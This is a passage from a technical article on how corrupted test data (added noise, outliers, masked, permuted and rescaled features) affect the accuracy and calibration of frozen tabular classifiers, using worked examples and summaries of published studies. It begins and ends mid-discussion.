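| 0 | 4.44 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4.00 | 0.897 | 0.908 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 3.08 | 0.866 | 0.906 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 2.22 | 0.827 | 0.908 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 0.788 | 0.912 | 0.12 |

Accuracy falls by twelve percentage points, while mean confidence barely changes. The model's confidence is below 0.9 only when x lies within 0.49 of zero. About 29% of clean values lie in that band, and 28% still do at s = 0.8, because noise moves roughly as many values out of the band as into it. With much stronger noise, more values lie far from zero and mean confidence rises. At s = 2, accuracy is 0.649 and mean confidence is 0.945.

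The outdated slope does not reduce accuracy, because predicting +1 for positive x is still the best possible rule, but it makes the probabilities wrong. The model is overconfident at every value of x, with no underconfidence to offset it, so the calibration error equals the confidence gap of 0.12. Log loss rises from 0.221 to 0.639 at s = 0.8, close to the 0.693 that a constant probability of 0.5 would give.

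### Predictors measured differently in development and in use

The same mismatch occurs in medicine without anyone adding noise on purpose. Research studies often record blood pressure as the average of several standardised readings, while a busy practice has less time and different devices. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated how such differences affect logistic regression, the standard model for clinical risk. They fitted models to 2,000 simulated patients, tested them on 2,000 others, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of 432 scenarios. The predictor had a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement noise had one of 0.5, 1 or 2.

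Their main measure of calibration is the *calibration slope*, which they get by regressing the observed outcomes on the model's predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predicted probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. In the two-class example at s = 0.8, the calibration slope is 1.6/4.444 = 0.36.

These results are for one predictor with purely random error. The c-statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher predicted risk than one without it.

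| Noise in use, compared with development | c-statistic, development | c-statistic, use | Median calibration slope | Brier score, development | Brier score, use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 | 0.204 | 0.257 |
| Equal | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 | 0.217 | 0.218 |
| Smaller | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 | 0.230 | 0.220 |

The middle row matters most because it shows that a model stays calibrated when its predictors are equally noisy in development and in use, although the noise limits how well it can separate patients. Luijken and colleagues conclude that miscalibration comes from the difference between the two settings, not from measurement error itself. The bottom row supports this. When the instruments were better in use than in development, the ranking and the Brier score both improved, but the model was badly underconfident because it still gave the readings the low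 weight that suited the noisier development data.

In a corruption test, the "clean" data matter as much as the added noise. Real training features already contain measurement error, so added noise imitates an increase in error. The damage depends on how large that increase is compared with the spread in the training data. In the simulations with two predictors, the damage was also milder when one predictor was measured the same way throughout.

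### A noise test on dynamic feature selection

In *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification*, Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) ran a noise test on five real tabular datasets, covering diabetes, heart disease, cirrhosis, wines and yeast proteins. Dynamic feature selection acquires features one at a time, choosing each according to what is already known about the case, as a doctor does when ordering tests. The researchers added normally distributed noise to half of the features, in the test data only, with a standard deviation σ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 or 2.0.

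The table compares four methods, each with a budget of 30% or 70% of the features. CART-DFS uses a decision tree and ReMLP-DFS a neural network, while DIME and VIP are earlier methods built on neural networks. Each cell gives accuracy followed by ECE, averaged over the datasets.

| Method | Budget | No noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART-DFS | 30% | 0.72 / 0.09 | 0.70 / 0.09 | 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.61 / 0.15 | 0.55 / 0.19 |
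| CART-DFS | 70% | 0.77 / 0.09 | 0.77 / 0.08 | 0.74 / 0.11 | 0.66 / 0.17 | 0.57 / 0.25 |
| ReMLP-DFS | 30% | 0.74 / 0.07 | 0.73 / 0.08 | 0.73 / 0.09 | 0.66 / 0.12 | 0.59 / 0.22 |
| ReMLP-DFS | 70% | 0.78 / 0.08 | 0.78 / 0.09 | 0.76 / 0.09 | 0.70 / 0.18 | 0.60 / 0.32 |
| DIME | 30% | 0.72 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.08 | 0.66 / 0.15 | 0.61 / 0.21 |
| DIME | 70% | 0.78 / 0.08 | 0.78 / 0.07 | 0.77 / 0.08 | 0.74 / 0.10 | 0.64 / 0.22 |
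| VIP | 30% | 0.68 / 0.23 | 0.69 / 0.23 | 0.68 / 0.22 | 0.68 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.12 |
| VIP | 70% | 0.75 / 0.24 | 0.75 / 0.24 | 0.75 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.21 | 0.68 / 0.17 |

For the first three methods, ECE rose by roughly as much as accuracy fell. This would happen if an overconfident model's mean confidence stayed constant, because each point of lost accuracy would add a point to the gap between confidence and accuracy. ReMLP-DFS with the larger budget lost 18 points of accuracy and gained 24 points of ECE, which suggests that its confidence rose, as it does in the two-class example at s = 2. Under the strongest noise, the first three methods were slightly more accurate with 70% of the features than with 30%, but they were also more overconfident and worse calibrated.

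VIP was the only method whose ECE fell as the noise grew. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the lower ECE has two possible explanations. If VIP was overconfident, its mean confidence with the larger budget must have fallen from about 0.99 to 0.85, which would be a good response to noise. If it was underconfident, its confidence stayed near 0.51 at every noise level while its accuracy fell toward that value. The second explanation fits better with the other three methods, whose confidence mostly seems to have changed little, but only the signed confidence gap would show which is correct.

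Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues write that they computed mean predictive entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes, but the figures they publish are for *epistemic variance*, which measures how much a set of auxiliary models disagree with the main one. With the larger budget, noise raised epistemic variance from 0.045 to 0.068 for CART-DFS and from 0.013 to 0.038 for ReMLP-DFS. The auxiliary models do not change the main model's predicted probabilities, however, so ReMLP-DFS could still reach an ECE of 0.32 even though its epistemic variance nearly tripled.

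Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues conclude that the methods tolerate the noise that measurement error might cause, because accuracy fell by less than four points up to σ = 0.2. Whether this holds depends on the instrument, since σ = 0.2 on a standardised feature means a reliability ratio of 0.96, whereas Luijken and colleagues simulated ratios from 0.80 down to 0.20. Some of the datasets are also small (178 wines, 303 heart patients), so differences of a point or two in ECE mean little.

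### What independent noise leaves out

Real measurement errors often break the assumptions of the classical model, and each departure does a different kind of damage.

Replacing a glucose monitor with another maker's product can bias every reading by a constant amount. Luijken and colleagues found that a bias of 0.25 barely changed the calibration slope or the c-statistic, but made the models overestimate risk across the whole range of predictions. Where the measurements were also noisier in use, correcting the overestimate would have meant lowering every predicted log-odds by about 0.22.

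In the two-class example, a shift of +0.5 gives an accuracy of 0.838, close to the 0.847 under noise with the same mean squared displacement. But after the shift, 76% of +1 predictions and 98% of −1 predictions are right, whereas under noise the two are right equally often. A drifting sensor's bias grows with time, so an average over the whole test set may not match performance in any single month of use.

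Suppose nine sensors measure the same x and the model averages them. With independent noise of s = 0.8 on each sensor, the errors largely cancel and accuracy is 0.888. If a fluctuating power supply gives all nine the same error, nothing cancels and accuracy is 0.788. Independent noise does more harm to a model that relies on differences between features, because a shared error cancels when one feature is subtracted from another. These opposite effects may be why Khomiakov and Frellsen saw little difference between correlated and uncorrelated noise once they averaged accuracy over many datasets.

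**Errors that depend on the true value.** Keogh and White cite evidence that people's food diaries misstate intake by an amount that depends on their true intake. Each person also tends to repeat the same error, so averaging repeated diaries does not remove it. Sometimes the size of the random error grows with the true value. If the noise in the two-class example has a standard deviation of 0.8 times |x|, the mean squared displacement is still 0.64, but accuracy is 0.822 instead of 0.788 because values near the boundary, which are the easiest to push across, now get the smallest errors.

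Measurement error can depend on the outcome. For example, a doctor who suspects a disease may measure that patient more carefully. Luijken and colleagues changed the error variance for patients with the condition when the model was used, but not when it was developed. Doubling the variance lowered the calibration slope to 0.55, and halving it raised the slope to 1.29. Random noise added without regard to the labels cannot reproduce this effect. It also does not cover errors chosen by searching for the most harmful ones.

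### Contamination and outliers

The standard description of gross errors is the *Tukey–Huber contamination model*. Most observations come from a clean distribution F, and a fraction ε come from some other distribution H:

$$F_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon H.$$

Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026) emphasise in *Cellwise Outliers* that the model assumes nothing about H. Statisticians designed it to find methods that work whatever the bad data look like. In its original form, each row is either entirely clean or entirely contaminated. Hubert and colleagues review the newer *cellwise* version, in which individual values go wrong and the rest of the row remains usable.

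The outlier corruption of van der Lende and colleagues shifts values up or down by three standard deviations. Considered one value at a time, this is cellwise contamination with a specific choice of error. But it departs from the formal model, in which the bad value is independent of the one it replaces. Here the corrupted value depends on the original, and a refitted model could exploit that regularity.

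In the two-class example, an affected row from class +1 lands near 3.8 or −2.2, depending on the sign of the outlier. The model therefore classifies only half of the affected rows correctly, but they lie so far from the boundary that its mean confidence in them is 0.999. On average, each affected row adds about 0.5 to the total gap. At s = 0.8, accuracy is 0.582, mean confidence is 0.981 and the confidence gap is 0.40, more than three times the gap under noise at the same s. Log loss is 3.96, because the wrong predictions typically give the true class a probability of less than one in ten thousand.

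Equal values of s are not a fair comparison, since outliers move the data much further. Matching the two corruptions at a mean squared displacement of 0.9 reverses the order:

| Corruption | Severity s | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.95 | 0.762 | 0.916 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Outliers | 0.10 | 0.868 | 0.918 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Displacement does not measure harm, because moving a row further once it has crossed the decision boundary adds no classification error. A typical row needs to move by 0.8 to cross, so most of a three-unit error is surplus, and half of the outliers push the row in the harmless direction. Noise spreads the same total displacement over all the rows. Outliers are still far worse for the rows they hit, where the confidence gap is 0.50. Even at s = 0.10, where accuracy is 0.868, log loss is almost as high as that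 of a model that always predicts a probability of 0.5.

### Why three standard deviations is a narrow choice

Real outliers vary in size, and some are obvious. In a table of 297 cars used by Hubert and colleagues, the Ssangyong Rodius is recorded as taking 0 seconds to reach 60 miles per hour. The outliers in the corruption test are harder to find. If an operator of the two-class model rejects every value beyond ±3, the check catches 91% of the outliers that move a row further from the boundary on its own side, where the model still classifies the row correctly. It catches only 9% of those that carry a row across the boundary, because they land near 2.2, where clean values also occur.

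The size of the error also determines which metrics change. With errors of one standard deviation, predictions on affected rows in the example are still right 68% of the time. At three standard deviations, accuracy on those rows has fallen to its minimum of 50% and confidence has reached its maximum, so larger errors change neither. Log loss keeps growing: at s = 0.1, it rises from 0.69 to 6.7 when the error increases from 3 to 30 standard deviations, as a slipped decimal point might cause. A study that reports only accuracy and ECE would show no difference between these two error sizes.

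The example also simplifies by giving outliers random signs, whereas a failing sensor may spike only upwards. If every outlier were +3, accuracy would be the same, but only because the classes are equally common. At s = 0.8 the model would assign 90% of all rows to class +1. If only a fifth of the rows belonged to that class, the model would classify about 20% of affected rows correctly when all outliers were upward and about 80% when all were downward.

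Some outlying values are unusual only in combination with other features. In the car data, the width of the Fiat 500 Abarth is unremarkable on its own but looks too small given the car's top speed and acceleration. Checks on single columns cannot detect an error of this kind, and adding a fixed three standard deviations produces one only by accident. An outlier may also be a correct measurement of an unusual case, and Hubert and colleagues point out that such values can be valuable information. The corruption test treats every outlier as an error unrelated to the label, so it cannot show whether a model responds sensibly to a patient whose blood pressure really is extremely high.

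## Masked and permuted values

Masking and permutation remove a feature's original value entirely, whereas noise and outliers distort it but leave part of it in place. Masking substitutes a fixed number, usually the training mean, as a data pipeline might when a sensor fails or a form field is empty. Permutation substitutes the same feature's value from another row, as happens when a laboratory swaps two samples or a database join attaches one customer's payment history to another's application. Ovadia and colleagues used a similar corruption on advertising data, replacing categories at random. Permutation preserves each feature's own distribution, so checking columns one at a time won't reveal it, but it breaks the feature's link to the label and often its links to other features.

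### Equal accuracy, different confidence

At s = 0.8, masking and permutation both reduce accuracy in the two-class example to 0.582, because the model is right on only half of the affected rows.

Masking and permutation affect confidence differently. Masking sets x to 0, where the model gives each class a probability of 0.5. That is the correct probability for a row with no information, so mean confidence also falls to 0.582 and the gap between confidence and accuracy stays at zero. A permuted value comes from the same distribution as the original, so the model's confidences are distributed as they are on clean data. Mean confidence stays at 0.909, and the gap is 0.33.

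The correct probability after permutation has a simple form. Because swapped and original values look alike, seeing a value gives no clue to whether it belongs to the row. With probability 1 − s it does, and the clean-data probability p applies. With probability s it does not, and only the *base rate* π, the overall share of the class, applies:

$$P(+1 \mid x') = (1-s)\,p(x') + s\,\pi.$$

With s = 0.8 and π = 0.5, this probability always lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At x = 0.8, the model gives class +1 a probability of 0.97, but the correct probability is 0.59.

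| Corruption at s = 0.8 | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Brier score | Log loss | Lowest achievable log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.067 | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| Masking | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.213 | 0.599 | 0.599 |
| Permutation | 0.582 | 0.909 | 0.360 | 1.643 | 0.678 |

The last column gives the log loss of a model that outputs the correct probabilities for the corrupted data. The frozen model already does this under masking, while even the best possible model barely improves on 0.693, the log loss of always predicting 0.5, under permutation. The results differ because a masked value is recognisable, since an exact zero almost never occurs in clean data, whereas nothing marks a permuted value as wrong. Although accuracy is equal, the masked data retain about six times as much information about the label as the permuted data, measured by the reduction in log loss below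 0.693.

### When the fill-in value is not neutral

The good result for masking depends on what the model predicts for an average row. Zero is the training mean only after standardisation. Suppose the feature is blood pressure, with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 15, and the program writes the zero before standardising. The standardised value is then (0 − 120)/15 = −8. At −8, the two-class model's log-odds are −35.6, so it assigns every masked row to class −1 with a probability of almost 1. Accuracy at s = 0.8 is still 0.582, but mean confidence is 0.98 and log loss is 14.3.

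Filling in the true mean can also make a model overconfident. If a fifth of the rows belong to class +1, the mean of x shifts from 0 to −0.48, towards the larger class. A model trained on such data gives class +1 a probability of 2.9% at that value, but 20% of the masked rows belong to it, so the model is 97% confident on these rows and right on 80% of them. This happens because the model uses the mean value as evidence for the larger class, on top of the base rate. The neutral fill-in value is x = 0, halfway between the class means, and finding it requires knowledge of the model as well as the data.

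In regression, masking can make a model overconfident even when the mean is the best guess. Suppose a standardised target has a correlation of 0.9 with one standardised feature, and a linear model outputs the same standard deviation, 0.436, for every row. When the feature is masked, the model correctly predicts the average target, but its interval is no wider than before. Its 90% intervals cover only 53% of the targets on masked rows and 41% on permuted rows. The model is overconfident in both cases because it has no way to widen the interval when the feature is uninformative.

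Even when a special token marks missing input, a model's confidence may not fall in proportion to its accuracy. Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, tested five language models on texts after altering up to 95% of the words. Of the seven kinds of alteration, replacing words with the mask token typically hurt accuracy most. Uncertainty often rose as more words were altered, but more slowly than accuracy fell.

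### Redundant features and the choice of donor

With several features, the result also depends on how much they overlap. Suppose again that nine sensors measure the same x and the model averages them, this time without noise. Masking 80% of the values at random leaves at least one sensor unmasked in 87% of rows, which is enough to give the average the right sign. But the zeros that replace the masked values move the average towards the boundary, so confidence falls much further than accuracy.

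| Corruption of the nine sensors at s = 0.8 | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, each value separately | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Permutation, a new donor row for each value | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Permutation, one donor for all replaced values in a row | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Permutation of whole records | 0.58 | 0.91 |

Under masking, the model is now underconfident by nearly 20 percentage points. Under permutation, it is overconfident by 8 points if each replaced value comes from a different donor, and by 31 if they all come from the same one. Values from different donors partly cancel in the average, which lowers confidence, while the few original values still shift the prediction towards the right class. With a single donor, the replaced values form a consistent record of the wrong case.

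Van der Lende and colleagues do not make clear which kind of donor they used. In this example the choice changes the confidence gap by a factor of about four, so comparing permutation results between papers requires knowing which kind each one used.

### Why a value is missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines which values go missing, a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin's work in 1976.

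- Values are *missing completely at random* if the chance of losing one has nothing to do with any of the data, as when a technician drops a test tube.
- They are *missing at random*, despite the similar name, if the chance depends only on data that remain observed. A clinic may measure cholesterol mostly in older patients, for example, but record everyone's age. Among patients of the same age, the missing values are then like the recorded ones.
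- They are *missing not at random* if the chance depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. People with high incomes may decline to state them, and a sensor may go blank when the reading exceeds its range.

Random masking produces only the first kind. It is common in benchmarks. *One Table, Many Queries* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes 30% of the values this way to compare how methods rank at filling in missing values and at prediction. Random masking is also the easiest kind for a frozen model to handle. The masked rows are a random sample of all rows, so they have the usual class shares and the missing values have the usual mean. Filling in that mean is therefore right on average, and there is no pattern in which values are missing for the model to misinterpret.

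The result is different when a sensor goes blank above its range. Suppose that in the two-class example every x above 0.8 is missing and the pipeline fills in 0. This affects half of class +1 and almost none of class −1, or about 25% of all rows. The model predicts +1 only when x is positive, so it assigns all the affected rows to class −1, although 99% of them belong to class +1.

| Missing values, 25% of rows | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
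|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Every value above 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

In the second case, the blank almost reveals the label, so a model trained on such blanks could classify these rows nearly perfectly. The frozen model was trained without blanks and misclassifies nearly all of these rows. A test that masked values at random at the same rate would have shown perfect calibration.

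Missingness at random can also bias a frozen model's predictions. If the clinic's model receives the overall mean in place of a young patient's missing cholesterol value, that mean is too high for the patient's age, and the recorded age would have allowed a better estimate. The model then errs in the same direction for most young patients. Random masking affects all ages equally, so it would mix these errors with opposite ones for older patients.

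### Removing features by relevance

When a sensor fails, a whole column goes missing, and the harm depends on which column. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, tested this on 12 datasets with 24 models, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and language models. They trained each model on all the features and then removed some from the test data, replacing numerical values with the training mean and categorical values with the most frequent category. They rejected filling with zeros because it would add an artificial shift.

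Cheng and colleagues removed features one at a time, in random combinations, and in order of relevance, starting with either the most or the least relevant. They measured relevance by each feature's correlation with the target. Removing a strongly correlated feature reduced performance more than removing a weakly correlated one. Across sets of removed features, the loss in performance had a correlation of 0.74 with the sum of the features' correlations with the target. Removing some of the least relevant features even improved performance. The sum is an imperfect guide to the loss because it counts each feature in full, even when features carry overlapping information. In the nine-sensor example, removing one sensor would add a strong correlation to the sum without reducing accuracy.

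The average losses for six of the models on the four two-class datasets show how much models differ. Each loss is a percentage of the model's accuracy on clean data. CatBoost and XGBoost are boosted trees, NODE is a neural network built to resemble a set of trees, and TabLLM is a language model adapted to tables. TabPFN is a *tabular foundation model*, meaning it learned from many other tables in advance and predicts on a new one from labelled rows given as context.

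| Model | Clean rank (of 24) | 20% removed | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 2 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 23.8 | 33.2 |
| XGBoost | 3 | 7.6 | 21.8 | 26.1 | 32.8 | 37.5 |
| TabPFN | 7 | 4.8 | 11.8 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 30.9 |
| TabLLM | 9 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Plain neural network | 13 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.5 | 27.1 |
| NODE | 22 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 10.9 | 17.9 |

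NODE's performance drops little partly because it was poor to begin with, which the regression results show more clearly. When every feature is set to its mean, all rows are identical and a model can only output a constant, whose root-mean-square error is at least the standard deviation of the target. NODE's error rose by only 0.9% on average between having all the features and having none, so even with all of them it explained at most about 2% of the variance and was little better than a constant prediction. CatBoost's error rose by 167% because it had learned a great deal from the features.

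The same reasoning raises a doubt about TabLLM's loss of only 8%. If all rows are identical, accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class, so TabLLM's clean accuracy would have been barely above that share. This seems unlikely for a model that ranked ninth of 24. Its inputs may have kept some information that the other models' inputs lost.

Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy, error and ranking, but not calibration. Their results therefore show which missing features reduce performance most, but not whether the models became less confident without them. Models retrained on the reduced data did better, so part of each drop in performance comes from how the frozen model handles missing features rather than from the missing information.

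### A test on 62 tissue samples

Habib, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *GOTabPFN*, compared masking with permutation on one model and recorded its confidence. Their system, also called GOTabPFN, compresses very wide tables for a frozen version of TabPFN. They ran their most detailed checks on a colon dataset with 2,000 features and only 62 samples, 40 in one class and 22 in the other, so each sample accounts for 1.6 percentage points of accuracy.

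Setting every feature to zero gave an accuracy of 64.5%, and so did setting every feature to its mean. Both figures equal 40/62, the share of the larger class, which is what a model gets if it gives that class as its answer for every identical row. Permutation gave 54.8%, or 34 of 62. This is lower because the model still divided its predictions between the classes. If the predictions have the same class shares as the labels but no connection to them, the expected accuracy is

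$$\left(\tfrac{40}{62}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{22}{62}\right)^2 = 0.542.$$

A model with no useful information can have an accuracy of 64.5% if its answers are constant or 54.2% if they vary, on the same data. The ten-point difference therefore does not show that permutation destroyed more information than masking.

Habib and colleagues obtained the 54.8% by permuting whole rows of features, so each record stayed intact but was paired with another sample's label. In a separate test, they permuted a growing share of the columns across samples and compared this with replacing the same share of columns with their means.

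| Share of columns affected | Accuracy, permuted | Accuracy, replaced by mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| 25% | 88.7% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 74.2% | 98.4% |
| 75% | 62.9% | 61.3% |
| 100% | 58.1% | 64.5% |

At 50%, the result fell by 15 samples under permutation but did not fall under mean replacement. GOTabPFN's design may explain the difference. The model divides the features into groups, subtracts the training means and combines each group into one number by a weighted sum. A feature set to its mean adds nothing to that sum, but a permuted feature adds another sample's value. The sudden fall in the last column, from 98.4% to 61.3%, is harder to interpret because the result at each level may depend heavily on which features the program happened to pick.

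The confidence figures fit the pattern of the nine sensors. Mean confidence was 0.967 on clean data and 0.795 after every column was permuted separately. Accuracy after column-wise permutation was 58.1%, so confidence exceeded accuracy by about 0.21. Permuting whole rows cannot change mean confidence, because the model receives the same records. With accuracy at 54.8%, the gap there must be about 0.967 − 0.548 = 0.42. Breaking up the records therefore halved the overconfidence. In the nine-sensor example, drawing separate donors reduced it further, to about a quarter.

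The model's mean confidence on constant "blank" inputs was 0.883. Predictions on a constant input can be right for at most 64.5% of the samples, so the model was overconfident by at least 0.24. A real model may likewise respond to an empty record with far more confidence than the base rate justifies. As Habib and colleagues stress, confidence fell under these corruptions, so the model was not uniformly overconfident on unfamiliar input. But confidence fell by 8 to 17 points, while accuracy fell by at least 34.

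The clean accuracy of 98.4% covers all 62 samples, and the model in these checks had probably been fitted to those samples and their labels. Cross-validation, which tests only on samples left out of fitting, gave an accuracy of 88.2%. The model's clean confidence and the size of the falls may therefore both be larger than they would be for new patients.

### Impossible combinations

The best-known objection to permutation comes from research on explaining models. *Permutation importance* scores a feature by shuffling its values and measuring how much the model's error rises. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that this score misleads when features depend on one another, because shuffling forces the model to extrapolate. For example, if a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status makes it predict for pregnant men. Borgonovo, Cappelli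 and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give other examples of impossible inputs, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

Numerical features can have the same problem in a less obvious form. If two standardised, normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.45 in clean data, and only 0.3% of rows differ by more than three times that. After one feature is permuted, 34% do. Each value is still ordinary on its own, but these rows lie where the model had almost no training data.

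Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the effect with a simulated target that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Two features with a weight of 1 had a correlation of 0.9, and three others with the same weight were independent. A fitted linear model correctly ranked the five as equally important. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. A linear model extends its straight line into regions without data, and its predictions are accurate there because the true relation is also linear. A decision tree can only average the training rows that share a branch with the new point. When shuffling creates an impossible combination of feature values, those rows may come from either end of the data, so the prediction can change a lot even if the shuffled feature has no effect on the target.

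An importance score is supposed to describe what a model learned about real cases, so the model's behaviour on pregnant men is a distraction. A corruption test measures how the model behaves when the data are wrong, and wrong data do contain impossible combinations. If a faulty join produces a record of a pregnant man, the model will still output a probability, and its user needs to know whether that probability is reliable. On this view, the test should measure extrapolation too.

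The reply is sound, but only for combinations that a real fault would produce and that would reach the model. A hospital system may automatically reject a record of a pregnant man, in which case the model's response to it does not matter. Swapped blood samples produce no impossible combinations within the blood results, because all the results move together, though they may clash with the patient's age or sex. A misaligned join gives all the columns from one table the same wrong donor. Drawing a new donor for every value creates the most impossible combinations and resembles neither fault. It also caused the least overconfidence of the three permutations in the nine-sensor example, so a test using it could understate the danger from a swapped record.

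To avoid extrapolation, experimenters can restrict the permutation. One method predicts the feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors among rows. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this could still produce points outside the range of the data, so they first convert each feature to a normal distribution and convert it back afterwards. If the relations between the features fit a Gaussian copula, the new points provably have the same distribution as the originals.

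Restricted permutation is a much milder corruption at the same s. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the prediction errors have variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so replacing one error with another changes the value by a mean square of 0.38, compared with 2 for an ordinary permutation. Restricted permutation also removes only the information that the feature adds to the others. In the nine-sensor example it would change nothing, since each sensor is perfectly predictable from the other eight. It can therefore measure how much a model depends on a feature's unique information, but it cannot simulate a swapped sample, where the values belong to someone else.

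## Rescaled features

Rescaling is the only one of the five corruptions that loses no information, because dividing by the scaling factor recovers the original value. It imitates a change in amplifier gain, a column recorded in new units, or a pipeline that skips normalisation. A frozen model isn't given the factor, so it processes the rescaled values as ordinary readings.

### Overconfidence with no loss of accuracy

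In the two-class example, rescaling leaves accuracy at 0.909 at every severity. At s = 0.8 the model computes 4.444 × 1.8x, so its log-odds slope on the original feature is 8.0, while the correct slope is still 4.444. Predictions made with 90% confidence are then right only 77% of the time.

| Factor | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.820 | −0.09 | 0.271 |
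| 1 (clean) | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0 | 0.221 |
| 1.4 | 0.909 | 0.936 | 0.03 | 0.234 |
| 1.8 | 0.909 | 0.951 | 0.04 | 0.261 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.991 | 0.08 | 1.141 |

The gap is at most 0.091, the error rate on clean data, because confidence cannot exceed 1. Noise at s = 0.8 produced a gap of 0.12 and outliers one of 0.40, so a study that reports only ECE will tend to make rescaling look mild. Log loss has no upper bound. At a factor of 10, the model still classifies 91% of rows correctly, but its log loss is well above 0.693, the value for always predicting a probability of 0.5.

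A sensor that loses half its gain shrinks the feature's values, which makes the model underconfident. The test by van der Lende and colleagues cannot show this because its formula only stretches values, by at most a factor of 1.8.

Accuracy is unchanged here because the boundary between the classes lies exactly at the feature's mean. If only a fifth of the rows belong to class +1, the boundary moves away from the mean, and multiplying the standardised values by 1.8 moves some rows across it. Accuracy then falls from 0.933 to 0.902, and the share of rows assigned to class +1 rises from 18% to 27%. With several features, stretching just one of them also lowers accuracy, because that feature gains weight relative to the rest.

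### Why a unit error is mostly a shift

Multiplying a standardised feature is a poor imitation of a change of units. Suppose weight has a mean of 70 kg and a standard deviation of 15 kg in the training data, and a clinic starts to enter pounds. A person of w kilograms should have the standardised value z = (w − 70)/15. The pipeline still subtracts 70 and divides by 15, so it produces

$$z' = \frac{2.205w - 70}{15} = 2.205z + 5.6.$$

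The error multiplies the standardized values by 2.205 and also shifts them by 5.6 standard deviations, and the shift accounts for 96% of the mean squared displacement. A unit error with factor c turns a standardized value z into cz + (c − 1)μ/σ, where μ and σ are the training mean and standard deviation. The error is a pure stretch only if μ is zero. This is nearly true of voltages that swing around zero, as in a brain recording, but weights, ages and blood pressures have means well above zero.

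If x in the two-class example were such a weight, stretching it by 2.205 would leave the frozen model's accuracy at 0.909 and raise its mean confidence to 0.96. But the full unit error would put almost every row on the positive side, reducing accuracy to 0.50 with a mean confidence of 0.999.

Unit errors in temperature are worse still. Fahrenheit readings in a Celsius column are stretched by exactly 1.8, the factor at s = 0.8, but they also shift up by 123 standard deviations if body temperature has a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Skipping normalisation would turn the standardised weight z into 15z + 70.

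Tools that inject errors into the table before standardisation include the shift automatically. *CURED* (2026), a demonstrator for creating and repairing data errors, multiplies a numeric cell by 10 to imitate a wrongly recorded unit. *Picket* (2020), which detects corrupted rows, was tested with cells 10 times too large or too small. In the weight column, these two errors turn a standardised value z into 10z + 42 and 0.1z − 4.2. Both papers corrupt individual cells, which suits occasional slips better than a change that affects every row. *CURED* can also make an error depend on another column, as it would if only one clinic used pounds.

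A simple range check catches many unit errors. If weights are normally distributed, rejecting standardised values beyond ±3 removes 88% of the rows entered in pounds. The remaining rows belong to light people whose recorded weights are unusual but believable, such as someone who weighs 50 kg and appears as 110 kg. A pure change of gain leaves most individual values inside the range but changes the column's standard deviation. Fifty rows are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 10%, so a stretch of 1.8 would be obvious without labels.

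### Why ReLU networks become certain

In the example, confidence approaches 1 because the log-odds are linear in x. Most neural networks are not linear, but many behave like linear models far from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t. The proof has four steps.

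1. Each ReLU unit is either off or passes its input through unchanged. For a fixed pattern of units on and off, the whole network is one linear formula plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and in each region its class scores are f(x) = Vx + a, with V and a fixed for that region.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing factor α, so that it moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that the line cannot leave one and come back to it later. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some α the input stays in the same region for good.
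3. In that last region, the score of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is row k of V and ⟨v_k, x⟩ is its product with x. The lead of the top class over any other class therefore grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the top class k* a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-\alpha\langle v_{k^*}-v_l,\,x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}.$$

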